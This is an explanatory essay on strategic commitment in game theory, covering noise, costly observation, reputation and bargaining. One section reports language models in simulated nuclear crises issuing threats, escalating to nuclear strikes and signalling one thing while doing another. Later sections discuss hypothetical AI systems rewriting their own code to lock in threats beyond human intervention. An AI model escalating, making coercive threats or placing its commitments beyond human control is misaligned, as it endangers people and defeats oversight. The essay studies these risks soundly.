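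Other commitments fail because nobody can tell whether the threatener has kept them. In 1950, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, said it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without them. It had not yet set the basic amounts, so no country could have checked afterwards whether its allotment had been raised or cut. Schelling thought the scheme implausible for this reason.

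Counting successes and failures wouldn't show whether pledging helps either, because leaders choose when to make pledges. A high success rate could simply mean that they pledge mostly when they expect to prevail, and a low rate that they pledge mostly when they are already in trouble.

In an experiment, researchers can decide who faces a threat. But survey respondents who find automated threats more credible are judging a hypothetical crisis, and a government might act differently in a real one. In the German experiment on extortion, students played for real money but couldn't know that they faced a fixed strategy.

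### Simulated crises between language models

Payne studied threats by having language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in fictional crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew.

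Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then gave a public signal of their intentions, which could include a conditional threat, and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each action had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

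At least one model made nuclear signals in every game, and in 95 per cent of games both did. Payne also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games, counting every game in which a model took an action numbered 450 or higher. Three of the actions in that range are limited nuclear strikes of increasing severity. The actions numbered 850 and 950 are worded as threats, the first to target major cities and demand surrender, the second to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning. The figure therefore covers extreme threats as well as use, and the share of games in which a weapon hit a target may be lower. Play reached 850 or higher in 76 per cent of games.

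Models reached strategic nuclear war, the top of the scale, three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions numbered 950 and 725. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

The threats seldom seemed to work:

| What a model did | Cases | How often the opponent de-escalated next |
|---|---|---|
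| Took any nuclear-level action (125 or higher) | 268 | 25 per cent |
| Took an action numbered 450 or higher | 28 | 14 per cent |
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 285 | 27 per cent |

The middle row comes from Payne's detailed breakdown, but his main text gives 18 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, so the last row mostly describes how opponents treated one model, which often did less than it said it would.

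These figures probably understate how well the threats deterred. Many of the threats took the form "if you advance further, we will respond". An opponent who then stays where it is has complied, but Payne counts this as a failure because the opponent didn't step down. The figures also don't include how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether threats made them more likely to step down, less likely, or neither.

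In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint. Its opponents came to expect this and pushed forward. This reputation hurt GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline approaching, its past restraint became a poor guide to its behavior. It escalated sharply and won six of eight games. In one of them, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

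Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, but the two games in which Claude and GPT-5.2 each played themselves don't support a general rule. In Claude's game, both sides rated each other as credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but their game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

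The design of the games also encouraged escalation. A model gained territory by choosing a higher action than its opponent, and no citizens died. The instructions included warnings that backing down would lose allies, or that hesitation would mean annihilation. Payne defends the historical framing by noting that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. That shows the instructions didn't dictate every choice, but they could still have pushed all three models in the same direction. There were no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it.

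The games show how three models, which Payne expected newer versions to replace soon, acted under strong pressure to win. They provide little evidence of how governments would respond to the same threats. They also don't test commitment in Schelling's sense, because every model could threaten one thing and do another, and none could lock in a response and show it to its opponent before the opponent moved. To measure the effect of commitment, an experimenter would have to give one side that ability in some games and withhold it in others.

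## The case that the advantage is fragile

Commitment helps the leader because the follower reacts to it, and the theorem about leaders assumes that the follower knows exactly what the leader has committed to. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's move eliminates the leader's advantage.

### Why a follower might ignore what it sees

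*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) lists the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which are the same as those of the game with U and D apart from added constants. Without commitment, the players in that game end up at U and L, and the leader gets 1. If the leader visibly commits to D, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 2.

Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong action one time in a hundred, and that there is an equilibrium in which the leader always plays D. The follower expects D, so if it sees U, it concludes that it has misread the action and plays R anyway. But if the follower always plays R, the leader does better with U, which pays 3 instead of 2. So the leader won't stick to D, and a follower who can work this out won't expect it to. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader plays U, the follower plays L whatever it sees,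 and the leader gets 1. This argument doesn't depend on the error rate, so the result is the same even if the follower misreads only one action in a million.

Noise has a different effect in Chicken, because the outcome the leader wants is already an equilibrium. If Column expects Row to hold, it yields whatever it thinks it sees, so Row does best by holding and still gets 3.5, however much noise there is. But the opposite outcome, in which Row yields and Column drives on, is also an equilibrium at any level of noise. If Column expects Row to yield, it drives on even when it sees a steering wheel fly out of Row's window, because it assumes it was mistaken. Row foresees this and yields. With perfect observation, Column would swerve. Noise therefore leaves Row's preferred outcome possible, but Row can no longer bring it about by moving first.

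A driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel should disbelieve it only if he was already almost certain that the other driver wouldn't do it. Suppose Column misreads Row's move with probability ε, and thought beforehand that Row would bind itself with probability π. When Column sees a bound Row, the odds that it has seen correctly are π(1 − ε) to (1 − π)ε, which is better than even whenever π is greater than ε. With one misreading in a hundred, a Column who gave the commitment a 2 per cent chance beforehand is now 67 per cent sure of it, and yields. The follower in Bagwell's model ignores what it sees only because it is even more confident that the leader has played the equilibrium move.

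Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, turn this into a general objection. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so it has a reason to look, and the leader has a reason to influence what the follower sees. They cite a model by Giovanni Maggi in which the leader privately knows something that affects its choice, such as its costs. The follower can't predict the leader's action, so it pays attention to the signal, and commitment regains most of its value.

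### An equilibrium close to the leader's outcome

Bagwell's result covers only equilibria in which neither player randomises. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

In the game with U and D, the leader in this equilibrium plays D with probability 1 − ε and U with probability ε. A follower who sees D plays R. A follower who sees U has seen either a real U, which happens with probability ε(1 − ε), or a misread D, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ε. These are equally likely, so the follower is willing to randomise, and plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), which makes the leader indifferent between U and D. The leader averages 1.99 with 1 per cent noise, 1.875 with 10 per cent and 1.5 with 25 per cent. Above 25 per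 cent noise, the equilibrium disappears.

Because the leader occasionally plays U, the follower has a reason to pay attention. But there are two other equilibria, the one in which the leader gets 1 and another mixed one in which the leader rarely plays D, and theorists disagree about which of the three to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one favourable to the leader. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found an earlier version of this theory unusual because it rejects an equilibrium in which both players strictly prefer what they are doing in favour of one in which they don't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag tried various learning and evolutionary processes on Bagwell's example, and that almost all of them led to the outcome without commitment.

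The mixed equilibrium has counterparts in larger games. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, barring exact coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the noise-free outcomes always survives approximately when the noise is small. However, Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, showed that if the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price, no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation.

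*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this with students in Berlin, using the same U and D game with payoffs in German marks. A leader who committed to D earned 4.80 marks if the follower went along, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium without commitment. Each leader wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower saw only the outside before choosing. Players kept their roles throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

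| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders | Chose D in the first round | Chose D in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent, five rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 99 per cent, five rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 90 per cent, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 90 per cent, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Noise of 10 per cent put many leaders off at first, as Bagwell's argument suggests it should. But they came round to committing once they saw how followers behaved. In the noisy games, followers saw a signal of D 212 times and answered with L in only 16 of them. (Huck and Müller blamed boredom for the drift away from D when the signal was perfect.)

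The results fit the mixed equilibrium, but leaders would have learned to play the same way if followers had simply taken every signal at face value. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how followers respond to a signal of U from a leader who nearly always plays D, and there were too few such cases. Under either explanation, the advantage survived because followers didn't reason like the follower in Bagwell's proof.

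### Paying to look, and refusing to

The follower may need to spend time and attention to see the leader's move. Suppose that in the game with U and D, the follower can pay a small fee to see it. If the follower expects D, it saves the fee and plays R, and the leader then does better by switching to U. However small the fee, no equilibrium without randomization preserves the leader's gain.

Mixing helps here too. With a fee of 0.1, the leader can play D 90 per cent of the time, and the follower can pay to look half the time and otherwise play R without looking. The follower averages 0.9 either way. The leader averages 2 whether it plays D or U, so it keeps the whole gain from its commitment. D always earns it 2, while U earns 3 when the follower doesn't look and 1 when it does.

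This way out is often unavailable when the leader chooses from a continuous range. Morgan and Várdy proved in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games any small cost of looking gives the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't look. In the duopoly with a price of 120 minus total output, the leader has a single most profitable quantity for each combination of looking and guessing by the follower. The leader therefore doesn't randomize, and the follower never needs to look. Both firms make 40 units, and the leader's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,600. Morgan and Várdy also show that the value of commitment returns if players are slightly irrational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders in their laboratory experiment kept the advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.

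The leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can see. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compare a follower who can pay to see the leader's effort with one who can pay to see how well that effort turned out. The advantage vanishes in the first case, however small the cost. In the second, it survives in full if the cost is low enough, because the follower can predict the leader's effort but not the luck that affects the result, and so has something to learn from seeing it.

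The leader's advantage suffers far less when the follower sometimes sees nothing than when it sometimes sees something false. Suppose that chance alone decides whether the follower sees the leader's move, and that what it sees is always true. If the follower expects D, the leader gets 2 by playing D. Switching to U gets the leader 1 if the follower sees the move and 3 if it doesn't, so the leader does better with D as long as the follower sees the move more than half the time. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's duopoly example, the follower has to see the move at least three-quarters of the time for the leader to keep its advantage.

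A follower may even prefer not to see the leader's move. The duopoly follower earns 900 when it can see the leader's output and 1,600 when the leader knows that it can't. The follower loses because the leader knows it will see the output and takes advantage of that, not because the information itself is harmful. Similarly, in Chicken, if Row can see that Column is driving with its eyes shut, it is pointless for Row to throw out the steering wheel. The drivers are then back in the simultaneous game, where Column averages 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium instead of the 1.5 it gets as a follower.

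A bargainer can also weaken the other side's commitment by arranging not to observe it. Suppose two people can divide 10 euros if their demands add up to no more than 10, and otherwise get nothing. If the second hears the first demand 9, the best she can do is ask for 1. If she has visibly arranged not to hear the demand, the first can't count on her to ask for so little, and an even split becomes a reasonable guess for both. But arranging not to hear is itself a commitment, with the same weaknesses as any other. A duopolist who suspects that its rival will peek at its output has a reason to make 60 units, and a rival who does peek will cut back to 30.

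### Learning the odds from past play

Mixed commitments are also fragile because followers can't observe the probabilities directly. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study followers who must infer a fixed mixture from the leader's past actions in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* Their example is a pedestrian who judges a self-driving car by how often it has stopped before.

In the game with U and D, a leader who plays U 49 per cent of the time would average 2.49 against a follower who knew the odds. But if the follower relies on a tally of the leader's past moves, the tally after 100 rounds will still show more U than D about 42 per cent of the time, counting half the ties. The follower then picks L, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2, so the leader averages only about 1.65. If the leader plays U 40 per cent of the time, the tally is misleading only about 2 per cent of the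 time, and the leader averages 2.36. After 10 rounds, though, even this more cautious mixture averages 1.87, less than the 2 that the leader could get by always playing D.

Karabag and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for several types of follower. The leader's loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and less random strategies lose less. A leader who never randomises loses nothing after the first round. The theorem about leaders is so strong because of the extra payoff from mixing, but that payoff takes many rounds to collect. A leader who expects few meetings may therefore do better with a cruder policy that a follower can recognise at once.

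Followers may also see only some of what the leader does. A thief can watch the marked patrol cars at an airport but perhaps not the plainclothes officers. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) develops solution concepts for such cases, which lie between a fully visible commitment and an ordinary simultaneous game.

### A reputation in place of a binding device

A player who cannot commit to a fixed policy can try to build a reputation for following one. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that this can work almost as well as real commitment if the player is patient and meets a series of opponents who each care only about their own round.

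Suppose Row plays Chicken against 100 drivers in turn. Each driver knows how the earlier games went, and all of them start out giving a 1 per cent chance that Row is a fanatic who always holds. Row isn't a fanatic but holds every time. A driver who holds against Row must have thought Row at least as likely to yield as to hold. When Row then holds, the probability that Row is a fanatic at least doubles by Bayes' rule, because a fanatic was certain to hold and the drivers had put the overall chance of Row holding at half or less. Starting from 1 per cent, the probability can double at most six times without passing 100 per cent. So at most six drivers collide with Row, the rest yield, and Row averages at least 3.35.

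Even if the drivers initially see only a one-in-a-million chance that Row is a fanatic, the limit is 19 collisions, which Row can easily absorb over a thousand rounds. Because an ordinary Row can always imitate the fanatic, it must earn at least as much in any equilibrium as it would by doing so.

The argument fails against a single patient opponent. A driver who plays once yields as soon as Row seems more likely than not to hold, but a Column who expects to play all 100 rounds also considers later gains. It loses 5 in total by holding out for ten rounds, but gains 180 if Row then gives way for the other 90. The gamble is worthwhile if Column sees more than about a 3 per cent chance that it will work. Column may therefore hold even when it is 97 per cent sure that Row will hold too, and a collision it expected teaches it very little. The calculation that gave a limit of six collisions now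 gives a limit of 151, which is more than the 100 rounds in the game.

A patient opponent also needs to know more than a one-time driver, who only has to predict what Row will do now. A patient Column cares how Row would treat it later if it yielded, and it can't learn that from a long run of collisions. Column may also be trying to build its own reputation.

Adolph and Wolfstetter raise a different doubt, about where the fanatics come from. They use the *chain-store game*, in which an established firm faces a different potential rival in each of a series of markets. Fighting a rival is less profitable for the firm than sharing the market, but the firm does best if the rival stays out. If the last market is known, the firm has no reason to fight in any of them, by the same backward reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert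 Wilson avoided this conclusion by assuming a small chance that the firm is predisposed to fight, which keeps rivals out until near the end.

Adolph and Wolfstetter replaced the born fighter with a firm that can bind itself to a plan and chooses the plan for profit. Rivals see the plan with a small chance of error. In this version, rivals enter every market and the firm never fights. If a bound firm did plan to fight, its last planned fight couldn't deter later rivals, so planning it would make sense only if the rival in that market stayed out. But a firm that couldn't bind itself would have copied the plan in all the earlier markets, so the rival would have learned nothing from them and would still think it was probably facing an unbound firm that would give in. The rival would therefore enter, making the planned fight unprofitable.

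The firm in this model cannot commit to a random plan, which might restore its advantage, as mixing does for the leader in Bagwell's game. Still, the result suggests that a reputation depends on opponents believing that some players are stubborn without having calculated that stubbornness benefits them.

### When the leader has misjudged the follower

A leader can commit visibly and credibly and still lose because it misjudged the other player. Suppose Row rips out its steering wheel and, with probability *p*, faces a Column who will hold regardless, perhaps because this Column would rather crash than yield. Row gets 1 in that case and 3.5 otherwise, so its average payoff is 3.5 − 2.5*p*.

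If Row keeps its wheel and can recognise a stubborn Column in time, it yields and gets 1.5. Against an ordinary Column it averages 2.25, as in the mixed equilibrium. Keeping the wheel is therefore worth 2.25(1 − *p*) + 1.5*p* = 2.25 − 0.75*p*. This equals the value of committing when 1.25 = 1.75*p*, so keeping the wheel is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If Row and an ordinary Column could instead rely on each other to yield, each would get 3 and the threshold would drop to 50 per cent.

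That margin for error is large only because a crash in this table is barely worse than yielding. The next table shows the mixed equilibrium when a crash is worse for both drivers and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Payoff from a crash | Row's average against an ordinary Column if it doesn't bind itself | Flexibility pays more if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 71 per cent |
| −10 | 2.94 | 4.7 per cent |
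| −100 | 2.99 | 0.5 per cent |

A worse crash makes a mistaken commitment more harmful and also reduces the gain from a successful one. Two unbound drivers who both fear a collision nearly always yield, so Row already averages almost 3 and has little to gain from binding itself. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest in conflicts that could end in disaster, where commitment looks most dramatic.

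Row would like to bind itself but keep a way out in case it has misjudged Column. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared) studies a related problem, in which a principal sets limits for a better-informed agent who always wants to go further than the principal would like. If checking the agent's information is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause that lets the agent exceed the cap if it submits to a check. Row could vow to hold unless an inspection proved that Column would never swerve. With a perfect inspection, Row would average 3.5 − 2*p*, more than it gets from either a rigid vow or full flexibility. But an ordinary Column that fooled the inspectors would get 3.5 instead of 1.5, so the clause gives Column a reason to pretend it would never swerve, which is the pretence the vow was meant to defeat.

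Many real commitments are incomplete because the leader can bind itself only to a range of actions. A firm that builds a factory, for example, limits how much it can produce but doesn't fix the amount. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that if the available ranges divide the leader's options into successive intervals, its payoff lies between its worst payoff without commitment and the leader's value. With other kinds of ranges, the leader can do worse than if it couldn't commit at all.

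In one duopoly, where larger output lowers the cost of each extra unit, the leader earns 0.40 if it can commit to an exact quantity and 0.124 if both firms choose at once. Suppose instead that the leader must publicly commit to one of two ranges, either quantities above 1/8 of a unit and up to 1/3, or all other quantities. If it picks the second range, the follower may expect the leader to make only 1/8 of a unit, and so produce heavily. The leader's best reply is then to make 1/8, because it has ruled out the quantity it would prefer, and it earns 0.024. A leader that fears this outcome picks the first range, makes 1/3 of a unit and earns 0.081, about a third less than when both firms choose at once. It could avoid this loss if it were free to make no commitment.

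## The case that commitment ruins both sides when both use it

So far only one player at a time has been able to commit. But in Chicken, the second driver can also rip out their steering wheel.

Suppose each driver privately decides before the start whether to commit to holding by removing its steering wheel. The drivers then look at each other's cars. If only one wheel is missing, the driver who still has a wheel yields. If both are missing, the cars collide. If neither is missing, the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2.25 to each.

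| | Column binds | Column stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **Row binds** | 1, 1 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| **Row stays free** | 1.5, 3.5 | 2.25, 2.25 |

This is another game of Chicken, with binding in place of holding, so it again has three equilibria. In two of them exactly one driver binds and nobody crashes, but the drivers need some shared expectation about which of them it will be. Without one, the natural candidate is the mixed equilibrium, in which both bind with the same probability. Let *b* be the probability that the other driver binds. Then:

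- binding pays 1*b* + 3.5(1 − *b*) = 3.5 − 2.5*b*
- staying free pays 1.5*b* + 2.25(1 − *b*) = 2.25 − 0.75*b*

The two are equal when *b* is 5/7, and each driver then averages about 1.71, down from 2.25. Both drivers bind in 25 of every 49 plays and crash every time. Neither binds in 4 of every 49, and they crash in a quarter of those. Collisions therefore rise from 25 per cent of plays to about 53 per cent.

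Both drivers would be better off if someone had welded both wheels in place. But a driver who visibly welded only its own wheel would get 1.5, because the other driver would then bind for certain.

A worse crash makes the drivers more careful about binding:

| Payoff from a crash | Average if nobody can bind | Average if both can | Crashes if nobody can bind | Crashes if both can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
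| 1 | 2.25 | 1.71 | 25 per cent | 53 per cent |
| −10 | 2.94 | 2.87 | 0.17 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| −100 | 2.993 | 2.985 | 0.0024 per cent | 0.0049 per cent |

Crashes become about twice as common in every row, but the average loss shrinks. So the ability to bind doesn't by itself ruin two players who judge each other correctly, though it can if they misjudge each other. When a crash scores −100, binding is worthwhile only if the other driver binds less than about 0.5 per cent of the time. If both drivers wrongly believe the other binds less often than that, both bind and both get −100.

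### Racing to bind first

Capable players may make that mistake because they are in a hurry. If drivers can see each other's wheels before the start, a driver who commits at 11:50 beats one who planned to commit at noon. The second driver therefore has a reason to commit at 11:45, and the first to commit earlier still. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such a contest can push players into commitments they haven't thought through. He posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, and labelled it "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

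He has in mind agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It is also a coward, because it goes along with whatever incentives others have created, even maliciously. (The follower in the theorem about leaders is a coward in this sense.) When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

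Each agent also has a good reason to wait, since with more thought it would choose a better commitment. But if it waits, it may learn that the other has already committed, and then it will give in. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a pot of money grow or taking most of it and ending the game. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would collectively gain by learning more before they commit, but each has an incentive to commit early, when it knows less.

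As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

Who is "first" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on who acts earlier. Suppose Row binds itself on Monday and Column, who hasn't heard, binds itself on Tuesday. Row gains nothing by being earlier, and they crash. Now suppose Column can predict on Monday that Row will certainly bind itself on Friday. If Column gives in because of that prediction, Row has won the race before binding itself.

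Prediction could increase the pressure to commit early. Some decision theorists recommend being *updateless*, which means sticking to the policy that looked best before one learned certain facts, even if those facts favour something else. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. He combines this with *acausal bargaining*, in which agents that can't communicate respond to predictions of each other's reasoning. An agent in that position can't bluff, because the others predict its actual thoughts, and it has a reason to commit before it thinks further. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and Kokotajlo is unsure whether acausal bargaining is real.

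### Two ideas of a fair share

Even a purely defensive commitment can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two very capable AI systems that think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* gives, and the other as demanding more than the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

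Two standard definitions of a fair division are the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They often agree, but they can differ. Suppose two systems, A and B, have 100 units of a resource to divide, and A can use at most 50 of them while B can use them all. If A gets *x*, the product of the gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 50, so the Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B twice as much as A, because B's maximum is twice A's, so A gets about 33 and B about 67.

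If A has adopted the Nash solution and B the other one, A will ask for 50 and B for 67. Each will treat the other's demand as bullying and punish it, even though the other sincerely considers it fair. Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify much more work on preventing this outcome, not that it is likely by default.

### Would capable agents fall into this?

The obvious objection is that agents this clever would see the trap, since even an ordinary reader can. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit sooner than they otherwise would, so they may not yet be as wise as we are in every relevant way. Even if they are wiser, they may make unforeseen mistakes. A related objection is that a system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this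 is true but wouldn't count on it.

Another reply is that in practice people seldom threaten each other with ruin or carry out such threats, largely because of reputation. Kokotajlo agrees that reputation usually prevents this. Even a coward won't hand over their lunch money if that will bring the bully back every day. Suppose a victim loses 10 units by giving in and 100 by resisting, and resisting once ends the demands. The victim should resist if giving in would bring more than nine further demands. But if the victim would lose 10,000 by resisting, giving in is better unless it would bring about a thousand more demands. Reputation therefore protects victims poorly when a single threat is devastating.

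Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this protection might be weaker among AI systems:

- An AI system might adopt a drastic, permanent commitment just by changing its code, whereas people can rarely summon lifelong resolve at will. (Whether anyone else would believe the change is a separate problem.)
- Other agents might find such commitments easier to believe than human ones, especially if they can predict the system's reasoning.
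- Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people are, so they would have less to fear from making threats.
- A system may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would take advantage of any sign of weakness, in which case it has little reason to protect its reputation.

He adds that people sometimes make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially when they answer to no higher authority, so it would not be enough for an AI system to behave only as well as people do.

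*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how commitment could also give people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. The ability to commit would help these agents cooperate, but would also let them make credible threats. Some of these commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. If several parties hand over decisions for this reason, their agents may hold incompatible commitments that nobody can withdraw.

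These arguments concern what could happen, and Kokotajlo does not estimate how likely it is. A race in his sense requires agents that give in to any commitment they learn the other side has made, so the case is weaker if capable systems do not behave that way.

### When demands overlap only slightly

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, challenged the idea that agents have to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) An agent gives in only to commitments it knows about, so it can think as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other side first. Each side then commits without seeing the other's commitment. Both know this, so neither expects an extreme demand to frighten the other, and both should aim for a nearly even split.

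The two sides' commitments might still be slightly incompatible. Suppose both commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. If each had vowed to destroy everything unless it got its share, both would end up with nothing. The post proposes a graded punishment instead. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with *x*, then *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* is 47. Their demands overlap by two points, and together they lose six.

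The extra half a point discourages greed. Without it, a side could commit to 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other side asked for only 30, and it would still get 49 against a demand of 51. With the extra punishment, a side that asks for 70 against 51 ends up with 28, and the other side gets 9.

The scheme works well only when the two demands add up to little more than 100 per cent. If both sides demand *d* per cent of the resource, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* per cent, which is 35 per cent at a demand of 55, 20 per cent at 60 and nothing at two-thirds. The two systems with different ideas of fairness, asking for 50 and 67 per cent, would end up with about 17 and 33, so half the resource would be lost. That is better than all-out war, but the outcome depends heavily on both sides having similar ideas of fairness and on both having adopted graded punishments.

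The author soon lost confidence in the argument. On 13 April the author still gave it a 75 per cent chance of working, but worried that an agent might imagine the other side accurately by accident while deciding what to do. By 16 April the author had found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent commits to a fair share, except that it will yield to anyone who issued an ultimatum before learning about this exception. The exception saves the agent from fights with opponents who are already bound, and it doesn't seem to encourage ultimatums, since it excludes anyone who issued one because of it. So each agent has a reason to add it. But if agents do add it, whoever binds itself early and in ignorance wins, and the race to commit early resumes. The author still thought that graded punishments might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one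 in the title.

### Two sides that may each be stubborn

Both sides can lose even if neither has committed itself, as long as each thinks the other might have. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two people who are dividing a sum of money and who both lose from delay. Each has a small chance of being stubborn, which means always demanding a certain share and never accepting less. The two stubborn demands add up to more than the whole sum. A person who isn't stubborn is flexible but can pretend to be stubborn.

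Once a bargainer shows that he is flexible while the other may still be stubborn, he might as well accept the other's demand at once, because the other has every reason to keep pretending to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul proved that if both can make offers often enough, in whatever order, the bargaining turns into a *war of attrition*, in which each side either holds out or concedes completely.

Suppose that Row and Column each demand 60 per cent, that each day of delay reduces what they eventually get by 1 per cent, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. A bargainer who concedes gets 40 per cent. If he waits another day, he loses 0.4 percentage points, but he gains 20 points if the other concedes. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding only if the other has a 2 per cent chance of conceding each day. In equilibrium, both concede at that rate.

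The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely he is to be stubborn. After about 230 days, any flexible bargainer has conceded, so anyone still holding out is stubborn. The first concession comes after 25 days on average. A flexible bargainer expects a payoff of 40, no more than if he had conceded at the start, so delay wastes the remaining 20 per cent of the money. If both demanded 80 per cent, the average wait would be 150 days and delay would waste 60 per cent.

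When the two sides differ, the weaker one often concedes immediately. Both sides must become certain of each other's stubbornness on the same day. If Row became certain first, a flexible Row would give up that day, and a flexible Column would have stopped conceding shortly before to wait for it. So if Row's reputation for stubbornness would otherwise grow too slowly, a flexible Row must sometimes concede at the start. If Row doesn't concede then, Column becomes more confident that he is stubborn.

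In general, if the two demands are written as fractions of the whole, a side concedes at the rate

(other side's daily cost of delay) × (1 − own demand) / (sum of the demands − 1).

The time a side's reputation takes to reach certainty is −ln(its initial chance of being stubborn) divided by this rate, and the side that takes longer is weaker. The table shows the effect of changing one thing about Row while keeping everything else as in the first example.

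| Change | Chance that Row concedes at once | Flexible Row's payoff | Flexible Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Row demands 70 per cent | 68 per cent | 40 | 51 |
| Delay costs Row twice as much | 90 per cent | 40 | 58 |
| Row's chance of being stubborn is 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 40 | 58 |

A larger demand makes Row weaker because Column would get less by conceding to it and so loses less by waiting. Row must therefore concede more slowly to keep Column indifferent between conceding and waiting, which means his refusals give Column less evidence that he is stubborn.

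Abreu and Gul also found that the waste disappears when stubbornness is very rare on both sides and bargainers can choose among many possible demands. Flexible bargainers then make almost compatible demands and agree almost immediately. The more patient side gets more, and two equally patient sides split the money evenly. In the first example, the two sides would lose 20 per cent however rare stubbornness was, but only because they are exactly alike and have just one demand to imitate.

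This result is reassuring about people, who can rarely bind themselves completely, but much less so about agents that can. The bargainers fail to reach any agreement only if both are stubborn. This happens one time in 10,000 when each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, but one time in four when each has a 50 per cent chance. Both of Kokotajlo's systems are certain to be stubborn by the time they meet, so neither will ever concede.

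There is some evidence that people bargain roughly as the model predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran the game in a laboratory with stubborn types built in, and participants imitated them. This supports the first half of the model's account, in which flexible people pretend to be stubborn.

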